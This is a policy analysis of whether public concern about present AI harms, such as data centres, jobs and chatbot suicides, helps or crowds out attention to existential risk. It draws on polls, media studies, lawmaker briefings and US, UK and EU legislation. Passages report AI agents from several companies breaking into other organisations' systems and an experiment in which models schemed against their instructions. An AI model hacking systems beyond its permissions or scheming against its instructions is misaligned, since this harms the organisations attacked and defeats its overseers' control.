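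A clearer case came in August 2025, when newspapers reported on teenagers who had killed themselves after talking to chatbots. According to *From catastrophic to concrete*, Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero through both open letters and the Bletchley summit, until the suicide stories sent them up. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low throughout. The stories seem to have made people more interested in regulating AI without changing their interest in existential risk, though that interest was already too low to fall much. Trippenbach and colleagues caution that search data are volatile and don't predict whether people will stay involved.

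### How much of the news is about extinction

Extinction takes up a small part of the news about AI risk, although critics sometimes say it crowds out everything else. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) analyses coverage in 27 countries, none of them in Latin America. Risks to society received the most coverage, followed by legal risks, risks to people's thinking and unsafe content. Existential risks came fifth, ahead of only environmental ones.

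Vicsek et al. (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, examined 208 articles from the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal in the year before generative AI took off, and found that they emphasised everyday uses and current impacts over speculative futures. These articles appeared before the open letters of 2023, so the low share of coverage for existential risk can't be only a reaction against that year's warnings.

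Political leaning affects which AI dangers the press describes. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) reports that left- and right-leaning outlets gave misinformation nearly the same share of their articles, 21.6 and 20.8 percent. But within one category of risk, right-leaning outlets concentrated on AI with dangerous capabilities that might cause extinction or escape human control. Readers of the right-leaning press have therefore seen existential risk covered there, although advocates of separation worry that present harms will make it look like a left-wing cause.

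These studies measure shares of coverage, and they predate the alarm of September 2026. Detecting displacement would require counting articles about existential risk in the weeks before and after a large scandal over a present harm. A fall in that number would be displacement if no other news explained it, but a fall in the share alone might only mean that newspapers were printing more about AI.

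### Worry can grow, but a committee's calendar is harder to stretch

People can worry about both extinction and deepfakes, and say so in a survey, without giving anything up, but legislators have to divide hearing days, staff and the text of bills between issues. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human qualities to AI, applies this distinction to Hoes and Gilardi's results. The results count against a simple version of the distraction argument for individuals, but leave open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention. The same caution applies to evidence that attention to present harms doesn't displace attention to existential risk.

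Suppose a committee has twelve days a year for hearings on AI and plans to spend three of them on existential risk. After a scandal over chatbots, it moves two of those three days to child safety. The total is still twelve days, but the share spent on existential risk has fallen from 25 percent to about 8 percent. Even if a survey found that all the members had become more worried about extinction because the scandal made them distrust AI companies, existential risk would still have lost two days of hearings.

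If the scandal instead leads the legislature to create a special committee on AI that meets forty days a year, existential risk would get four days even with only a tenth of the committee's time. Institutions tend to expand in steps, when somebody approves a new committee, budget or agency, and between those steps their time is nearly fixed. Attention to a present harm could therefore reduce the time spent on existential risk for a year and increase it afterwards. A researcher who stopped counting after six months would record only the reduction.

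Legislators can add a clause on advanced AI to a bill without removing one on deepfakes, but they have limited time to negotiate and limited willingness to fight. If companies object to both clauses, sponsors may give up the one that fewer voters have asked for. Researchers could find dropped clauses by comparing early drafts with the final bill, and could use the committee's calendar to identify topics it never discussed.

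## Whether everyday complaints about AI lead voters to existential risk

Each voter has only one vote, so everyday complaints about AI may compete with concern about existential risk to influence it. Someone angry about a new data centre may become more willing to believe that AI poses larger dangers. Or they may focus only on stopping the data centre, and politicians who promise to stop it may feel they have addressed the public's worries about AI. Americans already had many everyday complaints about AI when a warning of extinction reached a mass audience in September 2026.

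### A resignation and its aftermath

Warnings of another kind had come that summer from AI companies themselves. In late July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and it later acknowledged that they had also got into four other services. Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organisations, and Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked another company, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026).

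On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic after three years of training models there and at OpenAI. In posts on X, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and said that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He told the Wall Street Journal that things could be out of control by the end of 2027, according to International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction* (2026). His resignation post drew more than 110 million views.

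Colleagues backed him in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the chance of extinction within ten years at more than 10 percent. He said the company had no plan yet for controlling superintelligence, though he thought current models posed relatively little risk. Axios compared his estimate with older ones, including Geoffrey Hinton's 10 to 20 percent chance of extinction and Dario Amodei's 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly", which could include outcomes short of extinction.

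Politicians responded within a day. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, called AI a "catastrophic risk" on a daytime talk show. Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat, used the resignation to promote a bipartisan "AI Kill Switch Bill". His colleague Lori Trahan mentioned both the resignations and the models breaking out of their labs. None of the three brought up jobs or power bills.

President Trump linked everyday complaints about AI to fears of existential risk in order to dismiss both. On 14 September he called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax and grouped it with the Russia investigation, climate change and his impeachments (Basu, 2026, *I am the Hoax Buster*). In another post, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Will be bigger than internet*, he said that the people who predict AI will destroy the world and complain about data centres in their neighbourhoods had also warned about climate change. The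 next day Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that by "hoax" the president meant only that people would not all be dead in ten years, according to Truthout's *Describing Himself as a “Hoax Buster,” Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns*.

Discussing existential risk separately from AI's present harms offers limited protection against it becoming a partisan issue, because opponents can link the two whenever it suits them.

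Critics of the industry also tried to turn attention away from existential risk. Salon quoted Timnit Gebru's view that the "machine-god narrative" is meant to distract people from autonomous weapons, climate damage and bosses who use AI as an excuse to fire workers. Breakthrough Journal argued that fear of extinction had diverted attention from how people might misuse AI. The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here* told readers to think less about a future apocalypse and more about the software that selects bombing targets in Gaza. Yet it also called for governments to nationalise AI companies and build an international non-proliferation system, so its argument about present harms was not an argument against regulating superintelligence.

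### Sanders's proposed ban

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Bernie Sanders and the Texas Democrat Greg Casar, would permanently ban AI that exceeds human abilities across most domains or could destroy or disempower humanity. It would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence wrote safety rules. People who broke the law could face 20 years in prison, and companies could be forced to dissolve.

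MeriTalk dates the bill to 3 September, five days before Coxon resigned. But ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development* (2026) reports that Sanders promised on 9 September to introduce such a bill soon. He and Casar formally launched it on 23 September. Whichever date is right, Sanders's office justified the bill mainly by citing the summer's runaway agents. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) says the bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress.

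Sanders had proposed his moratorium on data centres in March, when he was campaigning mainly on electricity costs, the environment and jobs. The announcement of the September bill, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, mentions none of these and calls AI "an existential threat to humanity". Sanders clearly remained interested in existential risk after campaigning on everyday complaints. It is less clear that those complaints led to his interest, since he had already warned of catastrophe in his March bill.

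### Why the resignation got more attention than the hacks

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor give two reasons, besides the visceral appeal of extinction, why Coxon drew orders of magnitude more coverage than the agent hacks. The first is that people in AI safety, frustrated that the hacks had made so little impression, spoke to the media about Coxon eagerly and so unanimously that outsiders suspected coordination. The second is that the public learned that executives who think AI might kill everyone are racing to build it anyway.

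Neither reason involves jobs or power bills. Still, people who already disliked AI may have been quicker to believe warnings about extinction, and Axios noted that Americans' views of AI had been worsening over jobs, power bills and data centres long before extinction became a mainstream subject. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026) reported a March poll in which 70 percent expected AI to reduce job opportunities, 14 points more than a year earlier. This order of events is consistent with everyday complaints making people more receptive to concerns about extinction, but it is equally consistent with two separate reactions to a technology that was improving fast.

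### What the polls asked

The share of Americans who say they fear extinction from AI depends heavily on how the question is worded. David Shor, a data scientist who polls for Democrats, found that 64 percent of voters thought it very or somewhat likely that AI "could pose a threat to humanity's survival". Both "could" and "a threat" soften the claim, so someone who thinks the danger is remote can still agree. Among the 2026 polls described here, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports the lowest figure, and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the highest. A Politico poll, reported in The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), and a poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, fall between them.

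| Source | Date in 2026 | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain | 29 May–3 June | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
| The Blaze | 13–15 September | How great a risk AI poses of destroying humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Released 30 September | Concern that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat |
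| The Pulse of NH | 9–13 October | Whether the growth of AI brings a high risk of human extinction | 33% high risk |

The first poll was taken before Coxon's resignation and the others after it, but their questions differ too much to show how far he changed people's minds.

The October poll asked about several risks at once. Seventy-three percent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure systems, 65 percent saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs, 62 percent saw a high risk of people losing the ability to make decisions without it, and 54 percent saw a high risk of greater inequality. Extinction came last. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* reports a similar order in an earlier survey, in which 79 percent worried about technology's effect on children's development and 41 percent worried that some technology would end the human race.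 Respondents in both surveys could express concern about every risk, so the rankings don't mean that concern about jobs or children reduced concern about extinction.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on interviews in mid-September, found that people who expect AI to take jobs are also more pessimistic about it in other ways. This would fit the idea that worry about jobs makes people worry about other dangers. But pessimism about AI could also lead people to expect job losses, or a general distrust of technology could produce both.

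The trend gives less support to the idea that worry about AI's present harms leads to worry about existential risk. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned about that outcome rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 percent. Conservatives have everyday complaints about AI too. For example, 58 percent of Republicans oppose a new data centre in their community. If such complaints reliably made people fear extinction, conservative concern should have risen at least a little. Trump's position may have cancelled out a rise, though, and the two YouGov readings can't show when the gap opened.

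The polls show no clear sign of influence in the opposite direction either. In March, 55 percent of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. In late September, after three weeks of talk about extinction, 53 percent did. The share who think AI is having a negative effect on society rose from 36 percent in August to 39 percent in September, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, but that increase is small enough to be sampling error.

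### High concern and low salience

When Gallup (2026) asked Americans in July to name the country's most important problem, less than 0.5 percent mentioned computers or technology. The share was at most 1 percent in the other months listed in Gallup's *Most Important Problem*. Narayanan and Kapoor put the figure at about half a percent and guess that most of those people are thinking of something like a local data centre.

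These answers are compatible with Shor's 64 percent, because his question measured concern and Gallup's measures salience. The more a question forces people to choose, the worse AI does:

- In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), 44 percent of voters called AI very important to their vote. They could say this of as many of the 16 issues as they liked, and on average they did so for about eight. AI came eleventh.
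- In Jain's poll, which limited voters to two issues, 6 percent chose AI.
- Gallup's question asks for the single most important problem, and hardly anyone names AI.

Some of the difference may be due to timing, since Pew's figures came out a month after Coxon resigned and the others predate him.

Jain's figures also suggest that most voters who gave AI priority probably had reasons other than expecting extinction. Of all voters, 27 percent thought extinction likely, and exactly 25 percent thought so but did not put AI among their top two issues. That leaves about 2 percent who expected extinction and gave AI priority. They make up about a third of the 6 percent who gave AI priority, which is hardly more than the share of all voters who expected extinction, though rounding makes that third very approximate. Jain's explanation is that a danger stays theoretical until people see it in their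 own lives, after which opinion can move quickly. He compares this to abortion, where polls did not show how badly the end of *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans until it happened.

A legislator who supported a ban on superintelligence would therefore annoy few voters, but one who ignored the subject would also lose few votes. Voters react more strongly to local data centres. Pew found that 61 percent of voters dislike leaders who support building them nearby, and only 8 percent like such leaders.

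### The votes of 3 November

Voters acted on that dislike in the midterm elections. According to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026), CNBC counted 41 local measures on data centres in ten states, most of which proposed limiting construction, and voters sided against the industry in nearly all of them. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. *Revolting Against Data Centers* (Capital B, 2026) reported that opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution. Respondents to a Quinnipiac poll in March had given much the same reasons, citing electricity costs, water and noise.

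Extinction is not among these reasons, and local voters have little cause to raise it, because they can refuse a building permit but cannot stop a company from training a dangerous model somewhere else. The ballot measures are therefore good evidence that people will vote on a present harm from AI, but almost no evidence about whether they accept existential risk. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* describes fear of extinction and opposition to data centres as "two distinct channels of opposition directed at the same thing".

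National politicians have linked everyday complaints about AI to existential risk more often than local campaigns appear to have. Sanders did so in his March bill, and Trump did so from the other side. In mid-September Sanders and Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser, headlined a forum in Washington called the Pro-Human Assembly. According to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, Sanders complained there that a handful of very rich people were making the decisions about AI. That complaint applies equally to data centres and superintelligence, and people can share it without believing any forecast.

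### Should AI safety advocates join the opponents of data centres?

The best reason for an alliance is that opponents of data centres outnumber people who see a high risk of extinction. In the October poll, 81 percent of Democrats and 58 percent of Republicans opposed a data centre in their community, while 40 percent of Democrats and 24 percent of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. Opponents of data centres also have local organisations and have just won elections. Some groups that work on present harms would welcome an alliance. Evan Greer, who directs the digital rights group Fight for the Future, wants regulation that holds companies accountable for harm they have already done and prevents future harm, including harm by swarms of AI agents.

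Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026), a report from Shor's firm, found that voters see AI and the cost of living as one threat, in which an elite uses new technology to rig the system further in its favour. A campaigner could build on that distrust. But the report connects AI with prices and lost jobs, and voters would have to take a further step to worry about losing control of superintelligence.

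The main argument against joining is that the allies want something different. Residents who defeat a data centre have no reason to keep campaigning, even if the company builds it in the next county. A politician can win their votes by opposing the site without ever mentioning superintelligence. This is the most plausible way for everyday complaints to draw political effort away from existential risk, and it can happen without anyone arguing against that risk. ControlAI refuses to back moratoriums because they would not prevent superintelligence. Trump's post adds a tactical worry, since an open alliance would make it easier for him to portray the two groups as one.

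The strength of these objections depends on what the alliance asks for. They are strong objections to spending a campaign's time on planning disputes, but much weaker ones to a joint demand for safety rules. Quinnipiac found that 86 percent of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 74 percent have little or no trust in the companies' leaders. Opponents of data centres could support such a rule without changing their minds about extinction, and AI safety advocates would not have to pretend that water use was their main concern.

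### How to find out

Most polls interview new people each time, so they can't show whether a particular voter moved from one worry to another. A panel survey could, because it interviews the same people repeatedly. A pollster who had questioned a panel in August could test the effect of everyday complaints by questioning the same people again after Coxon's warning in September. If those complaints make people readier to accept existential risk, worry about extinction should have risen more among people who already worried about jobs or power bills than among those who didn't. The pollster would need to compare people who were equally worried about extinction beforehand, because someone who was already very worried can't become much more so.

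The November measures allow a similar comparison between places. Researchers could survey the same voters about existential risk before and after the vote, both in towns that fought over a data centre and in similar towns that did not. If concern about extinction rose more in the towns that had fought, that would be spillover. If it rose equally in both, but voters in the first group lost interest in national AI rules once they had won, the local victory would have reduced their motivation to push for more.

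An experiment could show more clearly whether everyday complaints about AI make people worry about extinction or merely coincide with that worry. Half the participants would answer questions about jobs, power bills and children before questions about extinction, and the other half would answer them in the reverse order. Unlike most existing survey experiments, this one should also make participants choose between issues, for example by letting them send their member of Congress one message, about either a local data centre or superintelligence. Starting with power bills might make people more worried about extinction but leave fewer of them willing to write about it.

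## What lawmakers accept: briefings, testimony and bills

Lawmakers may come to accept existential risk without pressure from voters if someone explains it to them in person. ControlAI has been briefing British lawmakers since December 2024, and it leads with the risk of extinction. Its results show how some lawmakers respond when they hear about existential risk on its own.

### A 45-minute briefing about extinction

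*What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes García Martínez's meetings with parliamentarians as a ControlAI policy adviser up to mid-May 2025. Just over a third of the parliamentarians were MPs, about as many sat in the House of Lords, and the rest sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. At least four in five knew little about AI beyond occasional use of tools such as ChatGPT.

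She began by showing lawmakers the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement and who had signed it, because they would have asked for proof if she had simply told them that AI might cause extinction. She then explained that developers don't fully understand the systems they train, and described an experiment in which AI models schemed against their instructions. Finally, she asked the lawmakers to publicly support ControlAI's campaign to regulate the most powerful AI. One in three agreed, although people had told ControlAI at the outset that lawmakers would never sign such a strongly worded statement.

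The harm done by social media convinced some lawmakers that governments should act early on AI. Others asked how anyone could manage superintelligence when governments hadn't even got videos of suicides off the internet. Everyday AI could also make the danger harder to believe. One staff member told García Martínez that ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes, "and not even very good ones".

Support kept growing. In March 2026 ControlAI's head, Andrea Miotti (2026), reported more than 110 British supporters and a success rate of about one in two. In their assessment, lgonza and a co-author put the total at 125 by 5 May, 93 of them at Westminster. About three staff had won this support in 16 months. The higher success rate could reflect better briefings, more alarming AI, or lawmakers' reassurance at seeing a hundred colleagues on the list.

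By then, the text these lawmakers were signing was milder than the briefing. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* notes that experts have called the risk of extinction a global priority, but the signatories themselves assert only that superintelligence "would compromise national and global security" and that Britain should regulate the most powerful systems. A peer who had doubts about extinction could therefore still sign it.

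Baroness Kidron, one of the signatories, has campaigned for years for children's safety online and led the Lords' fight over AI and copyright in 2025. Her work on present harms didn't stop her from supporting action on superintelligence, but one example isn't enough to show that it helped.

Getting the government to act has been much harder. ControlAI's supporters secured two debates in the House of Lords, and in March 2026 a group of MPs proposed letting a minister shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. In September Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a ban on superintelligence that ControlAI had drafted, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back the ban. His government answered that a ban was not the right approach, according to Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence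 ban, No 10 says no* (2026). The briefings also don't fully explain the lawmakers' support, since AI agents had broken into other companies' systems over the summer.

ControlAI has won acknowledgement from individual lawmakers and some time on Parliament's agenda, but no binding rule. People who campaign on present harms haven't won a general AI law in the UK either. Copyright dominated the last stage of a data bill in 2025, but the AI bill that ministers were expected to introduce never appeared, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

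ControlAI's results are harder to judge in the United States, where it gives no number of supporters to compare with the British one in three. According to lgonza, it briefed 18 members of Congress and staff in more than 90 congressional offices in about nine months. ControlAI also counts over 195,000 messages from constituents to their representatives. Miotti writes in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that ControlAI has shared a draft ban with offices of both parties.

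### How large a fair trial would have to be

These figures show that many lawmakers will listen to a warning of extinction, but they don't show that leading with extinction works better than linking it to present harms. The lawmakers chose to accept a meeting, ControlAI reports its own results, and the assessment lgonza co-wrote discloses ties to ControlAI. That assessment compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns, such as Zero Hour, which took five and a half years to sign up 246 parliamentarians for a climate and nature bill. But none of the eight was about AI, and nobody gave a similar group of lawmakers a briefing that linked extinction to present harms.

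A fair trial would assign lawmakers at random to a briefing on extinction alone or to one that also covered present harms, then ask all of them to sign the same statement. Suppose 33 percent sign after the first briefing and 23 percent after the second. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, the number of lawmakers needed in each group is:

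n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.28 × 0.72) + 0.842 × √(0.33 × 0.67 + 0.23 × 0.77)]² ÷ (0.33 − 0.23)² ≈ 316

Here 0.28 is the average of the two rates, 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.842 from the 80 percent chance of detection. The trial would need 632 lawmakers, and the House of Commons has only 650. If ControlAI had split its first 70 lawmakers into two groups of 35, it could have reliably detected only a very large difference, such as 33 percent versus 6 percent.

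At ControlAI's pace of about 160 meetings in 16 months, briefing 632 people would take more than five years. American state legislatures have over 7,000 members, so a trial there would be more realistic, especially if it used short video calls. Because colleagues might discuss the briefings, the organisers would have to assign whole legislatures to one briefing or the other, which would raise the number of legislators needed.

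### Two statements to the Senate

In 2023 American senators received both kinds of message in writing, four months apart. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) sorted AI's risks by how soon they would arrive. Privacy, copyright, bias and misinformation came first. He expected that within two or three years AI would be able to help people make biological weapons. The most distant risk was AI that nobody could control, which at the extreme might threaten humanity.

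Amodei admitted that this last danger might sound like science fiction. He thought it might be best to approach such an abstract and distant danger indirectly, through "more imminent risks that serve as practice". He mainly meant weapons rather than bias, which he covered in one paragraph. But the mandatory tests he proposed could cover bias and child safety as well as a model's ability to escape control, so one testing system would serve both people concerned with present harms and those concerned with existential risk.

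In November 2023, Malo Bourgon, the head of MIRI, told senators that extinction was the most likely outcome if developers built smarter-than-human AI before they had learned to align it (Bourgon, 2023, *U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*). He mentioned a present harm, the threat image generators posed to his wife's design business, but only to show how fast AI was improving. He asked for an office that could license the most advanced AI, and for an international coalition that would refuse to build smarter-than-human AI until scientists agreed it was safe.

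Congress passed neither man's proposals, and their audiences were too different for a comparison. Bourgon spoke at a forum whose title already included "Doomsday Scenarios", while Amodei testified at a general hearing on AI regulation. At that hearing, though, talk of bias didn't prevent discussion of extinction. Senator Blumenthal, who chaired it, brought up extinction in his opening remarks and later imagined a superhuman AI creating a pandemic virus on its own. The other two witnesses, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had done much to encourage his concern.

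At least for Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the senior Republican at the hearing, concern about present harms did not displace concern about the larger danger. They went on to introduce a bill in September 2025 to test advanced AI for dangers including loss of control, and a month later they proposed banning AI companions for children.

### What the laws name and what they require

Five measures show how much of this concern has made it into legal texts.

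| Measure | What happened to it | Risks it names | Main duties for the most powerful models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's executive order | Biden signed it in October 2023; Trump revoked it in January 2025 | Bias, fraud, loss of privacy and jobs; also weapons, cyberattacks and models that evade human control | Report training plans and safety-test results to the government |
| EU AI Act | In force since August 2024; duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025 | Threats to health, safety and fundamental rights; also "systemic risks" from the most capable models | Test models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents |
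| California's SB 1047 | Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 | Mass casualties, or damage of at least $500 million | Follow a safety plan, hire outside auditors, be able to shut the model down |
| California's SB 53 | Newsom signed it in September 2025 | Catastrophic risks, including models that evade control | Publish a safety plan, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025 | Much the same as SB 53 | Publish a safety plan, report serious incidents within 72 hours |

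Biden's order was the most thoroughly linked of the five. It directed agencies to protect civil rights, workers and consumers, and used a law written for national emergencies to make developers report on their most powerful models. Bourgon noticed that the order made companies report the results of their safety tests but left unclear whether they had to run any, so a company might avoid an awkward report by not testing.

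The order's repeal is some of the best evidence that present harms can make existential risk a partisan issue. In their 2024 platform, Republicans promised to repeal it, saying it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing Ideas" on AI. When Trump revoked it, the reporting duty for powerful models ended along with the sections on discrimination. However, he might well have revoked a narrower order too. In February 2026 his White House opposed a Utah AI safety bill that a Republican had written and that had nothing to do with racial bias.

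The European Union added rules on larger dangers to a law on present harms. The European Commission's first draft, in April 2021, covered uses such as hiring software and medical devices, and set no special duties for the most capable general-purpose models. ChatGPT came out during the negotiations, and the European Parliament and national governments then added such duties. The Future of Life Institute had campaigned for the law to cover general-purpose models. Late in 2023, France, Germany and Italy tried and failed to replace the binding duties with codes of conduct.

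This is a good example of work on present harms opening a policy window, because campaigners who wanted rules for powerful models didn't have to persuade the EU to start a new law, which would have taken years. But they had to accept a vague definition of "systemic risk". It includes serious effects on public health, security or fundamental rights, so officials can enforce these duties without believing that AI could cause human extinction. A code of practice that experts drew up in 2025 is more specific, and lists loss of control among the four risks that companies must always assess.

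The three American state bills deal only with catastrophes, but their supporters had broader concerns. SB 1047's co-sponsors included the Center for AI Safety's political arm and Economic Security California Action, which works on economic inequality, according to a California State Senate press release. SB 1047 and SB 53 also planned a public computing cluster, which gave people worried about the power of large companies their own reason to support the bills. State Senator Andrew Gounardes, one of the two sponsors of New York's RAISE Act, had already sponsored a law against addictive social media feeds for children.

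So allies don't have to put all their concerns in one bill. They can support a bill about catastrophic risk for different reasons, much as Stix and Maas recommended, and leave present harms to other bills. California did this in the autumn of 2025, when Newsom signed SB 53 and, two weeks later, a law on companion chatbots. If legislators had felt they had to choose between the two, one would probably have failed.

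The state laws require little, and a company can obey both and still build superintelligence. In most cases, SB 53 gives companies 15 days to report a serious incident, and a student complained in a column in The Progressive that no official could then do anything about it.

### Why SB 1047 failed

SB 1047 would have required more than SB 53 does, and people who fear extinction still disagree about why it failed. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares says he advised friends who were drafting the bill to be much more explicit about extinction and to include rules strong enough to prevent it. By his account, they wrote a milder bill, the legislature weakened it further, and Newsom vetoed it anyway.

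One of the drafters concluded that Soares's advice had been wrong, because the bill was slightly too controversial and a weaker version might have become law. Soares thought the bill had failed because politicians didn't understand that it was about extinction. He quoted Ted Cruz, who warned that regulation would put America behind China, and J.D. Vance, who thought it would entrench the largest companies. Both were talking about AI as an ordinary industry. Soares also asked why the drafters were requesting annual reports if they really believed everyone might die.

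Both men's theories predicted that a bill like SB 1047 would fail, so its failure doesn't show which theory is right, as Soares acknowledges. Testing them would have required comparing the fates of a blunter bill and a weaker one in California in the same year. Soares's quotations don't help much, because neither Cruz nor Vance had a vote in the California legislature.

Newsom's own explanation doesn't fit either theory very well. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. In the passage quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), he said the bill ignored whether a system made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and so might give the public "a false sense of security".

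These are typical concerns of people who work on present harms, and Newsom used them to reject a bill about catastrophe. He had also signed several narrower AI bills that month, including some on deepfakes. This is the closest thing to derailment in the American record. But Newsom didn't argue that those laws made SB 1047 unnecessary, and he agreed with its author that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting. Technology companies had also lobbied hard against the bill, so his stated reasons may not have been his main ones.

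Events a year later favour the drafter, at least on getting a bill signed. SB 53 dropped the shutdown requirement and the outside audits, and Newsom signed it even though it too applied only to the largest models. By then, however, an expert panel he had appointed had recommended transparency rules, and Anthropic had endorsed the bill. Soares could also answer that such a mild law is not much of a victory.

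A bill on present harms might not have done better either. Colorado passed a broad law against discrimination by AI in May 2024, but never put it fully into effect. In May 2026 its governor signed a weaker replacement, which mainly requires companies to notify people.

### Who protected the state laws?

Since 2025, all these state laws have faced the threat of pre-emption, in which Congress overrides them. This threat is a practical test of whether allies who care about present harms are useful to people who fear extinction. At first it threatened both groups' laws, so defending one group's laws also defended the other's.

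Cruz wanted to cut federal funding to states that enforced their own AI laws at any time in the next ten years. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 for an amendment by Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, that removed this measure from a budget bill (Butler, 2025, *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*). Blackburn champions children's safety online and Nashville's musicians, whom a Tennessee law protects against AI copies of their voices. A few days before the vote, she had agreed to a compromise with Cruz that shortened the period to five years and exempted laws on child safety and on people's voices and likenesses. She abandoned it after critics warned that the exemptions were too weak to work.

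If the exemptions had been stronger, Blackburn might have kept the deal, which would have left laws on catastrophic risk exposed. Concern about present harms thus protected frontier-safety laws (laws about the most advanced models) largely by accident. This mattered because neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act was law yet, and a funding threat might have discouraged both states from passing them. The vote was so lopsided partly because seventeen Republican governors had also objected to losing their states' powers.

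Supporters of pre-emption then began offering child-safety advocates a separate deal. In March 2026 they planned to attach pre-emption to a package of children's online safety bills, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption*. That same month the White House published proposals for Congress that would let states keep enforcing general laws to protect children and consumers. But states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", according to the document as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). SB 53 and the RAISE Act both regulate AI development.

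Associated Press' *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026) described the proposals as designed to win over wary members of both parties by addressing concerns about children and electricity bills. This is a more serious derailment than a hostile headline, because politicians were offering action on present harms in exchange for an end to state rules on the most advanced AI. Josh Gottheimer, a House Democrat, objected that the plan avoided holding AI companies accountable "under the guise of protecting children, communities, and creators".

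Putting both concerns in one state bill didn't protect it either. The Utah bill that the White House opposed would have required large developers to publish a public safety plan and, if children were likely to use their chatbots, a child protection plan. A state House committee approved it without dissent. The White House then called it "unfixable" and it died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Utah's Republican voters didn't seem to mind the bill. Its author, Doug Fiefia, beat a sitting senator in a primary that June with 69.5 percent of the vote.

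Child-safety advocates haven't accepted the exchange so far. The House passed its children's package in June 2026, but Blackburn and Blumenthal called it "dead on arrival" in the Senate, according to Common Dreams' *Senate Panel Advances Kids Online Safety Package Despite Civil Liberties Concerns*. They objected that the House had removed a duty on platforms to take reasonable care of minors. Because their concern was protecting children, a better children's bill might have satisfied them regardless of its effect on SB 53.

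The clearest sign of solidarity came the same month, over a draft bill by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. For three years, it would have overridden state laws on how companies develop AI, but not those on how people use it. Two consumer groups, Public Citizen and Public Knowledge, objected to the pre-emption, as did the AFL-CIO, America's largest federation of trade unions (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). They did so even though the draft spared most of the state laws that address their own concerns.

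Creators had more at stake. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that, besides the frontier-safety laws, the draft would have overridden a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. Writers and artists need these summaries to find out whether a company has used their work. Like the frontier-safety laws, the California law concerns how companies build AI, so an exemption for laws on AI's uses would not save it. Creators may therefore be more dependable allies against pre-emption than child-safety groups, whose laws are easy to exempt.

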